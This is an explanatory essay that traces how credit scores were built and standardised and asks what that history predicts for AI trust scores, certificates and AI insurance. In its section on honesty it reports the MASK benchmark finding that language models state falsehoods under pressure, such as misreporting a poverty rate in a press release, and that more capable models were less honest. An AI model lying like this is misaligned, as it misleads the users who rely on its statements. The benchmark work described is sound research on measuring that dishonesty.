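# What the History of Credit Scoring Predicts for AI Trustworthiness Scores

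## What is a credit score, and what would its counterpart for AI be?

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of failing to repay. Lenders, and companies that serve lenders, calculate it from records of how people handled earlier debts. The best-known American score comes from FICO, which William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in 1956 as Fair, Isaac & Company. Its most common version runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk. Lenders use scores to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. Early scores each served a single lender. A shared standard came later, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary US mortgages, helped establish it by adopting the FICO score in 1995.

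An AI trust score is any grade, number or pass/fail certificate that sums up how honest or reliable an AI system is. Such scores exist, and some buyers and insurers have begun to take them into account. If buyers and insurers required them, which parts of the history of credit scoring would repeat? That condition matters because a software company has little reason to inflate a grade that no customer asks for. People work at raising their credit scores, and argue about whether the scores are fair, because lenders use them to decide who gets a loan.

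### From old accounts to a scorecard

Credit score developers start with accounts whose outcomes are already known. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), they typically take two snapshots of the same people, 18 to 24 months apart. The first shows what a lender could have seen at the time, such as past payments, debts and the age of each account. The second shows who paid and who did not.

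The score's builder then has to decide what "did not pay" means. The default event is the recorded outcome that the score predicts, usually a payment 90 or more days late within about two years. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus that collect Americans' payment records, describes the FICO score it sells in roughly those terms. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, instead counted a loan as bad if it ran 60 days late in its first 18 months or if the lender ever wrote it off. A good loan was at least 18 months old and had never run more than 30 days late. A loan that once ran 45 days late is neither good nor bad under these definitions, and builders commonly drop such "indeterminate" cases from the sample. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, interviewed early Fair, Isaac staff and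 found that a borrower's file could change from good to bad if the analyst took the second snapshot a few months later.

The sample needs plenty of failures, which are scarce because most people repay their loans. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, gives a usual minimum of 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The rejected applicants are included because a lender sees repayment only from people it accepted, so the builder has to guess how the others would have done.

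From hundreds of candidate facts about each borrower, the builder keeps the few that predict best, typically eight to fifteen according to the Federal Reserve, and cuts each into ranges. Card balances, for instance, might fall below 50% of the credit limit, between 50% and 90%, or above 90%. A statistical method, usually logistic regression, then gives each range a weight. It works with the odds of repayment, meaning the number of people who pay for each one who defaults, and it assumes that the natural logarithm of those odds is a sum:

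ln(odds) = starting value + weight for fact 1 + weight for fact 2 + …

The method estimates all the weights together because the facts overlap, since people who miss payments often have high balances too. Before using the score, the builder tests it on a "hold-out" group of accounts not used to set the weights. In the FICO score, payment history accounts for about 35% of predictive accuracy, the amount of debt for about 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and types of credit and new credit for about 10% each.

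The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so if a clean payment record multiplies the odds of repayment by three and a half, it adds a fixed number of points to the score. This was useful because the first Fair, Isaac scorecards, as Poon recounts, were printed cards for clerks in small-town loan offices, who had no calculators. A clerk could look up each answer, write down its points and add up the column.

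### Turning odds into points

Few people want to read a log-odds of 4.1, so the last step converts it into a friendlier number. The builder picks a base score, the odds that go with it, and the number of points that should double the odds. Sinay and colleagues give the standard conversion:

score = base score + (points to double the odds ÷ ln 2) × (ln(odds) − ln(base odds))

Take an invented scale on which 600 points means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles them. Dividing 20 by ln 2 gives 28.85, and the formula reduces to

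score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds).

The implied chance of default is 1 ÷ (1 + odds):

| Score | Odds of repayment | Implied default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 660 | 240 to 1 | 0.4% |

Suppose a simple model uses this scale. Everyone starts with a log-odds of 2.0. Having no late payment in the past two years adds 1.25, card balances below half the limit add 0.6, and an account more than five years old adds 0.25. On the scorecard, those four values become 560, 36, 17 and 7 points. An applicant with all three advantages scores 620. The same applicant with one recent late payment would score 584, which means odds of about 17 to 1 and a default rate of about 5.5%.

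The scale is arbitrary. Sinay and colleagues set 650 points to mean odds of 4.7 to 1, with the odds doubling every 30 points, because that matched an existing bureau score on their set of loans. FICO has used an illustration in which 660 means odds of 10 to 1, while on the invented scale above it means 240 to 1. A lender who knows only that a borrower scored 660 therefore knows very little about how many such borrowers will default.

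### Ranking power and calibration

Ranking power is how well a score puts worse risks below better ones. Calibration is how closely the failure rate a score implies matches the observed rate. A score can rank risks well and still be poorly calibrated.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a common measure of ranking power, is the gap between the percentages of defaulters and payers who score below the cut-off that best separates the two groups. If 60% of eventual defaulters and 15% of payers score below 620, and no other cut-off separates them better, the statistic is 45, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 100 (perfect separation). The calculation doesn't use the predicted default rate. *Non-Linearity of Scorecard Log-Odds* (McDonald, Smith and colleagues, 2017), written by analysts at Lloyds Banking Group, points out that the statistics lenders most often use to judge scorecards measure ranking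 alone. Any rescaling that keeps borrowers in the same order leaves those statistics unchanged, so a scorecard can pass its usual tests while its implied default rates are badly wrong.

Suppose a recession halves the odds of repayment at every point on the invented scale. Borrowers at 620 now default at 3.2% instead of 1.6%, and those at 660 at 0.8% instead of 0.4%. The scores still rank borrowers in the same order, but a lender that accepts everyone at 620 or above will see about twice as many defaults as it planned for. It would have to raise its cut-off to 640 to restore the old odds for the lowest-scoring borrowers it accepts.

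Something similar happened in the financial crisis. Jennings, then FICO's chief research officer, reports in *Credit Scores Aren't Broken, But Are Being Enhanced With New Analytics* that a 2% default rate corresponded to a FICO score of about 650 to 670 in 2005–2006 and about 710 to 720 by 2007–2008. The pandemic had the opposite effect. FICO reports that the odds of repayment at a given score peaked in the pandemic's first years, when government stimulus and lenders' leniency kept defaults low, and then fell back towards their earlier level.

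FICO says its score ranks borrowers and was never a fixed estimate of risk. Outside evidence mostly supports this, although the claim also suits FICO as the seller, because it means a wave of unexpected defaults does not count against the product. In *Development and Validation of Credit-Scoring Models*, Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues (2007) built their own models from a US bank regulator's database and tested them on later data. The models ranked borrowers robustly into the near future, but the same methods were likely to fail at estimating actual default rates. The ranking can also be very strong. In Fair Isaac figures reproduced by the Federal Reserve, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with scores below 520, compared with under 1% among those with scores of 760 or more.

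The remedy is to keep checking scores against outcomes. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's table implies 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank is seeing 5 in 20. The bank should then adjust the odds it attaches to that score. It can do this only because it has outcome data, records of what happened after scoring.

The same distinction would apply to users of an AI trust score. A company choosing between two products could manage with a good ranking, but an insurer setting a premium has to know roughly how often the better product fails.

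### Honesty, accuracy and reliability

A credit score predicts one kind of event, but calling an AI system "trustworthy" can mean several things, three of which are easily confused.

An AI system is honest if it doesn't state what it represents internally as false, and accurate if it is right. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It asks a language model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It also gives the model a task that creates pressure to state something else, and counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. One of its facts is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model answers 11.4% whenever somebody simply asks, but writes "below 5%" in a press release for a politician who wants good news, it is accurate but dishonest. If it consistently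 answers 9% and also writes 9% in the press release, it is honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A buyer who chose among those models by using a test of factual knowledge as a stand-in for honesty would have tended to pick the less honest ones.

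Reliability is how consistently an AI system does a task correctly over repeated tries and changed conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing a customer's account. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is unreliable, even if its average success rate is high. One of their measures averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, while a second succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. Someone using the first agent can learn which two tasks to leave to a human.

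Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall reliability score, which makes it an AI trust score in the sense used here. It averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. They deliberately leave safety out of the average because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time could still score well. Their predictability measure applies the ideas of calibration and ranking to the agent's confidence in its own work. It does not show whether the overall score is itself calibrated, meaning that a given grade corresponds to a known rate of failure in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, warns that even the ranking of agents varies with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who marks the results.

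### Scorer, rated party and score user

Every score involves a scorer who produces it, a rated party whom it describes, and a score user who bases a decision on it. In an ordinary credit card application, the scorers are FICO and the credit bureau, the rated party is the applicant, and the score user is the bank. For an AI system, the scorer might be a testing company, the rated party the system's developer, and the score user a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

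One organisation can fill two of the roles. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both scorer and score user, and it bears the losses if the scorecard is bad. It is more awkward for the scorer to also be the rated party. FICO (2025) announced language models for financial firms that come with "Trust Scores", which rank the reliability of the models' outputs. The customer sets its own threshold for acting on an output, but FICO supplies both the models and the scores.

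What is being rated also matters. By the Federal Reserve's count, each national credit bureau held records on about 225 million people in 2007. Outside a recession, people who default mostly do so for unrelated reasons. Most people never asked for a score, and the law gives them rights against those who use it. A company that issues a bond usually asks for its rating and pays for it. Bond defaults are few and each company's circumstances are different, so analysts rely more on judgement, much as the Federal Reserve found bankers doing with multimillion-dollar business loans. A software product differs from both. Its developer can privately run a likely test many times and adjust the product before it is scored. The developer can also change the product a week later, leaving customers with a score for a version they no longer use. Thousands of customers may run copies of the same system, so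 a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Each customer also adds its own instructions, data and tools, so two buyers of a product with the same score may end up with systems that fail at quite different rates.

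## How did one credit score become the market standard?

American lenders shared information about borrowers long before they had a common score. Customers moved often and sometimes left debts behind, so merchants formed societies to warn one another. In the nineteenth century, companies began selling the same kind of information. Bhidé (2017) reports in *Formulaic Transparency* that about 1,500 local credit bureaus were operating by 1960. Their files recorded income, occupation, marital status and debts, along with remarks from neighbours and colleagues.

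A credit manager at a bank or department store collected this information and judged the applicant. Josh Lauer, who has written a history of the subject, says in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that part of the job was to guess whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. Managers could also turn people away because of their race, sex or marital status. Few lenders had checked statistically how well any of this worked.

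### Durand's study of 1941

David Durand made the first well-known check, in a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute. In *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, Durand (1941) reports that the 126 bankers who replied to a questionnaire put most weight on "moral characteristics", meaning reputation, past payment record and credit rating. These scored 162 on an index that set job-related factors at 100. Durand then compared good and bad loans in a sample of about 7,200 from 37 lenders. He had no usable data on character or past payments, so he couldn't test the factors that the bankers cared about most.

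He explains his measure, the "efficiency index", in *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941). At one New England bank, 78% of the bad loans but only 54.5% of the good ones had gone to people with less than ten years in their occupation. The index is the difference, 23.5 points. For a factor like this one, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be the same. The highest index in the study was 46, for the percentage of the price that buyers of new cars paid up front.

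Some results contradicted the bankers. They had almost completely ignored the borrower's sex and how long the borrower had lived at one address, but both mattered, and women were better risks than men. Income made no difference in most of the cash-loan samples. Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941) attributes this partly to lenders having already turned away anyone who earned too little.

Durand combined the best factors into formulas that separated good loans from bad better than any single factor did. He still expected them to interest statisticians more than lenders. Refusing a group of borrowers saves the cost of chasing them and writing off their debts, but it also gives up the income from those who would have paid. In *Appraisal of Results* (1941), he estimated how much worse than average a group had to be before a lender gained by refusing it:

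break-even ratio = (profit + collection costs + K × other costs) ÷ collection costs

Collection costs here include bad debts, and K is the share of the other costs that is overhead, which the lender still pays if it refuses a loan. In his example, a lender spends 15% of its revenue on collection and 60% on everything else, keeps 25% as profit, and has a K of one third. The ratio is (25 + 15 + 20) ÷ 15 = 4, so refusing a group raises profit only if collecting from it costs more than four times the average. The group his first formula rated lowest cost about four times the average. Lenders were already selecting carefully, and their interest rates covered the remaining losses, so even a formula that predicted default would have earned them almost nothing.

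### Fair, Isaac sells scorecards one lender at a time

Fair, Isaac met the same indifference in the 1950s. It wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain credit scoring and, according to former staff who spoke to Poon, got one reply. American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, had its first scorecards by 1958 and a system for all 800 of its offices by 1960.

Making a scorecard took a lot of manual work. Analysts, sometimes with their spouses, travelled to loan offices and photographed handwritten files page by page. Women working at home for a few cents a file turned the pages into numerical codes, which went onto punch cards. A finished scorecard cost about $32,000 and served only one lender, because Fair, Isaac held that a model built on one lender's customers would not work for another's. An applicant who went to three lenders could therefore get three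 unrelated scores. The gain for each lender was modest. The lender could make as many loans as before with fewer defaults, or more loans at the same default rate.

Credit scoring got a legal definition in the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex, race and other characteristics, and Regulation B, which implements the act, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness mechanically (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it over time. The regulation classifies every other method as "judgmental".

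BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems under Reg B* explains that a scoring system needs to meet the definition only if it takes the applicant's age into account. Even a system that meets the definition may not count being 62 or older against anyone.

### One scale at three bureaus

A common score became possible once the credit bureaus had put records from many lenders onto computers. The company that became Equifax had computerised 45 million files by 1970. Fair, Isaac had until then sold its scorecards partly as a way to avoid paying two or three dollars per bureau report. In the late 1970s, at a client's suggestion, it began to build scorecards from bureau data alone, which let banks choose whom to send credit card offers before anyone applied. It tried to build one model that would work at every bureau, but the bureaus recorded different facts in different ways, so it settled for a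 separate general model at each.

The general-purpose score came out in 1989, and by the end of 1991 all three national bureaus were selling a version. Fair, Isaac wasn't the first company to offer the bureaus a score, but it had already built scorecards for nearly every important lender. It persuaded those clients to ask the bureaus for the new product. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of the contract at the last minute, lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere.

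Fair, Isaac also scaled its three models so that a given number meant the same level of risk at each bureau. The formulas differed, but a lender could change bureaus without learning a new score. The FICO score was already becoming the standard for credit cards and personal loans before any government-sponsored company endorsed it. Mortgage lenders were slower to adopt it. A FICO executive told Marketplace that she had explained scoring to mortgage brokers over many lunches.

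### Freddie Mac's letter

Mortgage lenders worked from rulebooks that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes two problems with these rulebooks. Lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus loan looked much like another's B. The rules also relied on merged credit reports, which drew on several bureaus, and brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, could get entries changed. Fair, Isaac first planned to calculate a special mortgage score from these reports, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac refused to buy loans on that basis because they knew brokers manipulated the reports.

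Both companies wanted to automate. Fannie Mae in particular had tried an early form of artificial intelligence, with programs that imitated human underwriters, who decide whether a loan is safe to make. These programs were quick and consistent but did not predict default especially well, and by the mid-1990s statistical models of past mortgages were replacing them. Freddie Mac released its statistical system, Loan Prospector, to lenders in February 1995. The system used the finished FICO score as one input, although Freddie Mac could have put the bureaus' raw data into its own formula. Freddie Mac never explained this choice, even to Fair, Isaac.

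The industry letter followed on 11 July 1995. According to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac asked but did not require lenders to add bureau scores to their usual review and to look hardest at applicants with poor scores. It treated a score of about 660 as the minimum for a prime loan, meaning one safe enough for ordinary investors. Its research had found that borrowers scoring under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660.

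Fannie Mae adopted the same line in October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had no real choice, because lenders were selling it loans that met its rules but had already been rejected by Freddie Mac.

### Why the endorsement was not enough

Poon argues that this endorsement made a standard possible but did not guarantee one. A mortgage passes from a broker to a lender, then to a company that pools it with thousands of others, then to investors who buy shares in the pool, usually after a rating agency has graded it. Any of these parties could have picked a different score or read the same score differently. A pool's buyer and seller would then have disagreed about what was in it, as they had with the old letter grades.

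FICO became the standard for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought because it was built into the software that lenders used to sell to them. Both programs, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, also included the two companies' interpretation of the score. Outside that market, lenders and insurers were writing competing programs with their own data and methods, and they did not have to use FICO.

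Standard & Poor's, one of the main rating agencies, led many of these programs to use the FICO score. It had worked with Freddie Mac on scoring riskier loans, and it offered to validate other companies' underwriting systems. A vendor submitted 10,000 to 15,000 randomly chosen loans from three years, plus 1,000 bad ones. Standard & Poor's checked how well the system's scores matched the loans' performance and compared the results with those of rival systems. It repeated the test every six months, and the vendor had to promise not to change the system without telling the agency. Since Standard & Poor's used the FICO score in these tests and in its own rating model, a vendor that left it out made its clients' loans harder to rate. By 1999 the agency had also endorsed guidelines like Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's for choosing which FICO score to submit with a loan.

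This let investors describe a single loan and a pool of thousands in the same terms. They had previously relied on facts about the pool as a whole, such as its average interest rate and how widely the houses were spread across the country.

The timing supports Poon's account. Standard & Poor's analysts found that in 1998, three years after Freddie Mac's letter, only 50% of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in their data files. By 2003 almost all did. Her evidence is less clear on how much the rating agency contributed to this, since Standard & Poor's said it used scores because so many lenders already did. She also learned much of the early mortgage history from two former Fair, Isaac specialists, who had reason to remember their product's progress favorably.

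### From refusing borrowers to pricing them

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used the score as lenders had always used credit checks, to keep bad risks out. Everyone who qualified for a given type of loan got the same rate. But the scale ranks people below 660 as finely as those above it, and other lenders saw that they could charge more for a loan to someone with a score of 600 instead of refusing it. First Franklin, a lender that specialised in these "subprime" loans, had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Some lenders came to use hundreds of price levels.

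Durand had compared this kind of pricing to insurance in 1941 and thought it unlikely because lenders couldn't get the necessary tables of past experience. The bureau score gave every lender something close to such a table. In a 2004 study of 9.3 million mortgages, two Standard & Poor's employees found that interest rates had come to follow scores more closely since 1998, especially outside the prime market. Poon points out that the finding is somewhat circular because the lenders were using those scores to set the rates.

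Investors bought the resulting loans in large amounts. Sales of subprime mortgage securities not backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac rose from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2003 to $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Poon's history explains how a shared score made such securities easier to value and sell. It can't show how much of the boom the score caused, because low interest rates and rising house prices also contributed.

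### Prediction, cost, law or a dominant buyer?

Sellers of credit scores attribute the scores' success to better prediction. Ann Schnare, a senior vice-president of Freddie Mac, told American Banker that the company's research on actual mortgages had revealed how well general bureau scores predicted trouble. In July 1996, Federal Reserve economists Avery, Bostic and colleagues found in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* that scores were useful for gauging the relative risk of both applicants and existing borrowers. These findings are good evidence that scores contained information about mortgage default, but not that they predicted it better than experienced underwriters, who had also been reading credit histories.

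A fair test would run the same applications through both methods and then track who defaulted. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* describes the closest thing to such a test. The research, which Freddie Mac's own economists worked on, concluded that the automated system predicted better than traditional processing. That system, Loan Prospector, uses income, the down payment and other facts alongside the credit score, so the result supports statistical underwriting in general more than the FICO score.

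Bhidé thinks relying on general scores makes lending decisions worse, because bureau files leave out income and assets. He notes that over ten years about 9% of credit card balances were more than 90 days late, while only about 2.5% of small-business loans, which lenders examine more closely, were more than 31 days late. This is weak evidence, since card users and small businesses borrow for different reasons and on different terms. His argument is still plausible, because a lender with more information should be able to make better decisions. Scores ranked people well enough to be worth buying, but that doesn't explain why everyone bought the same one.

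Cost savings are better documented. Fannie Mae's automation project aimed to cut $1,000 from the cost of making a mortgage and to reduce the time from more than eight weeks to five days. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reported a later Fannie Mae study in which lenders that used automated underwriting at the point of sale said they saved about $1,300 a loan. By then about two-thirds of home mortgages went through automated systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Fannie Mae was describing the benefits of its own product, but lenders adopted it quickly, which suggests that the savings were real. However, the savings came from automation, which could have used the old rulebooks or another company's score.

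Legal protection helps explain why lenders chose an outside score. Bhidé reports that fair-lending examiners look harder at lenders who rely on judgement, and harder still if local staff can override the score. A lender's custom model can also attract questions about whether its variables stand in for race or sex. If the lender uses a general bureau score, the FDIC tells examiners in its guidance that they need no further information about the scoring system. Bhidé contrasts this with Europe, where he surveyed Handelsbanken and ten other large banks. He found that they made almost no use of general bureau scores and that some of the bankers didn't know they could buy one.

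The European comparison can't isolate the effect of the law, however, because European lenders share less information with bureaus, face stricter privacy rules, and had no equivalent of Freddie Mac telling them which score to use. Bhidé's other comparison, with American small-business lending, can't isolate it either. He says that the fair-lending rules behind consumer scoring don't apply there, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans too. The FDIC guidance he quotes dates from 2005, ten years after Freddie Mac's letter, so it is better evidence of why lenders kept the score than of why they adopted it.

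Demand from a dominant buyer best explains when the score became standard in mortgages, given how quickly Fannie Mae followed Freddie Mac. It doesn't explain the score's use in credit cards, where Fair, Isaac succeeded without such a buyer, or in the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never bought.

The best evidence for Poon's view is a change Fannie Mae made around 2000. After politicians and others complained that nobody could see how the FICO score worked, Fannie Mae took the score out of Desktop Underwriter's risk calculation and used raw bureau data instead, but it still required lenders to submit the score. Fannie Mae could evidently judge borrowers without the score, and Poon infers that investors still needed it to compare Fannie Mae's loans with everyone else's.

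### Who could do the same for AI?

Credit scoring depended first on pooled outcome data, and no organisation holds anything comparable for AI. Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on press reports, which can't give a failure rate because they leave out the times a system worked. Developers and cloud companies keep logs of use, but these often don't show whether an answer was right, and the companies have little reason to share them with an outside scorer. Insurers could build a pool from claims once they have paid enough of them.

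A common scale would be easier to supply. Rabanser and colleagues have shown how to calculate an overall reliability score, and standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have long experience of getting companies to agree on measurements. A new scorer would still need large customers willing to insist on its product, as Fair, Isaac had by 1989.

The obvious candidates for the dominant buyer are the US government and the big cloud companies that sell other developers' models on their platforms. A developer could ignore the government and still sell to most of the market, but a mortgage lender could hardly do the same with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The cloud companies reach more customers and run the software that could make a score a required field. But the largest also develop AI models, so they would be setting terms for their own competitors.

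Any large government can provide legal encouragement. The European Union's AI Act already includes a version of it. If a high-risk system follows the EU's official technical standards, regulators presume it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. This encourages pass/fail certificates more than numerical scores.

It is harder to find a counterpart to Standard & Poor's and the mortgage investors, who needed a shared score because they were dealing in thousands of loans they would never inspect. A hospital that buys an AI system keeps it, can test it on its own cases, and doesn't have to convince a stranger of its quality. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, are the closest match. If insurers wanted to pass on AI risks in bulk, reinsurers would have good reason to demand the same score on every policy, and they have the expertise to check it against claims. Until something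 like that happens, AI trust scores may remain like credit scores between 1958 and 1989, when many were in use and each was meaningful mainly to the organisation that paid for it.

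## How far have AI trust scores entered procurement and insurance?

By late 2026 a few insurers were selling cover to AI companies whose products had passed certain tests, and US government agencies were asking vendors for evidence that their models are truthful. But no dominant buyer had told the market which score to use. Insurers mostly moved towards covering less that year, and dozens asked regulators for permission to exclude losses from generative AI, regardless of the system's quality.

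### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs such as libel. Older policies don't mention generative AI, so insurers had been covering it without pricing it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, compares this with the "silent cyber" cover that insurers once gave against hacking.

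In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording most of these insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports how ISO's parent company, Verisk, describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

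According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses. The loss need only "arise out of" such a system for the exclusion to apply. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, gives an example from a white paper on workplace safety. If a company uses AI to investigate accidents and the AI's output contributes to a later injury, the insurer may refuse the claim. A seller of accident-investigation software co-wrote the white paper, but the example fits the exclusion's wording.

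Some insurers have proposed broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used. Fenwick finds similarly broad exclusions in policies covering company directors and employment disputes, while cyber policies have changed least. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

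State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, the news site The Information reported in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. The Washington think tank CSIS published the fullest account, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, in September 2026. It counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed for AI exclusions during the year.

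Approval of an exclusion doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force, from a review of filings in 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion, but the insurer may never do so. AIG obtained that option and said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

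These exclusions leave no role for an AI trust score because they apply to all generative AI, as if a lender refused everyone in a certain occupation without looking at individual applicants. A score becomes useful once an insurer offers to cover some generative AI and has to decide which. Subprime lenders reached that point when they used the FICO score to price loans for borrowers whom other lenders turned away.

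### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, is trying to make AI insurance work this way. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a pass/fail certificate for AI agents, alongside insurance for the agents that pass. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can require customers to take certain steps before certification.

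The most detailed public description comes from a customer. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, writes for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices and holds the certificate. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 more specific controls. Half of the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. A voice agent, for instance, faces tests that a coding agent does not. The requirements fall under six headings:

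| Heading | Examples of what AIUC-1 requires |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Preventing leaks between customers; limits on the agent's access to data |
| Security | Resistance to hidden instructions and other attacks; no unauthorised actions |
| Safety | Testing before release; controls on biased, deceptive or offensive output |
| Reliability | Safeguards against made-up answers and unsafe use of business software |
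| Accountability | Plans for failures; activity logs; telling users that they are talking to AI |
| Society | Safeguards against use in cyberattacks or for catastrophic harm |

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first works out which agents it wants to certify and what safeguards they already have, then fixes the gaps. AIUC next attacks the live system with thousands of simulated conversations, many modelled on real incidents, to see whether the system invents facts, leaks data or misuses its tools. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, the first such auditor, announced its accreditation in February (Schellman, 2026).

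A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may revise the standard each quarter as new kinds of attack appear. Standard & Poor's similarly retested mortgage underwriting systems every six months. Frequent revision suits a product that changes quickly, but it makes the certificate harder to check against outcomes. Two agents certified a year apart may have met different requirements, so the claims record of one is weaker evidence about the other.

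Very little of AIUC-1 concerns honesty or reliability in the sense used here. Four of its 51 requirements cover reliability. Two of these set safeguards, and the other two call for outside tests of those safeguards. A test for made-up answers mostly measures accuracy, not honesty. Deception appears only as one of several harmful outputs under safety. The certificate is closer to a security and management audit with behavioural tests added. That may be what a corporate buyer wants, but a pass doesn't show that the agent is honest.

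In February 2026, ElevenLabs took out the first insurance policy tied to the certificate. AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 risk categories, and ElevenLabs says the testing produces the "empirical risk profiles" insurers need. The policy covers events such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the premium, the limit or the exclusions, so an outsider can't tell whether better test results would have made the policy cheaper, as a better credit score makes a loan cheaper. The tests measure how often an agent fails under deliberate attack, so an insurer still has to work out how often ordinary use leads to a claim.

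### Other insurers make their own checks

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target for a particular system, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system misses it. CSIS reports that Munich Re covers an AI tool for screening mortgages after doing its own evaluation of the tool. As with the early Fair, Isaac scorecards, the measure fits one customer's use and nobody else needs to understand it.

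Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers poor AI performance, made-up answers and regulatory breaches, with limits of up to $25 million. Testudo, which started selling in January 2026, covers companies sued over their use of generative AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants structured questions about how they govern AI. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than test results, but they are easy to collect, and cyber insurers also began with questionnaires.

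In 2024, AXA XL added coverage to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models. A company whose staff only use ChatGPT doesn't qualify. Many businesses like this are hard to cover because most customers of a large AI company have never seen the training and testing records that AXA XL can request from a developer. A common score could help these customers most, because insurers could use one inspection of the model for thousands of policies.

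All this cover is small. AIUC offers the highest limits, at up to $50 million per customer, and according to CSIS, OpenAI could reportedly obtain only about $300 million for itself. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

### Government buyers ask for documents

Buyers have their own reason to want evidence about an AI system. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Several of them promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but for most other harms, a hospital or bank that uses the system bears nearly all of the loss.

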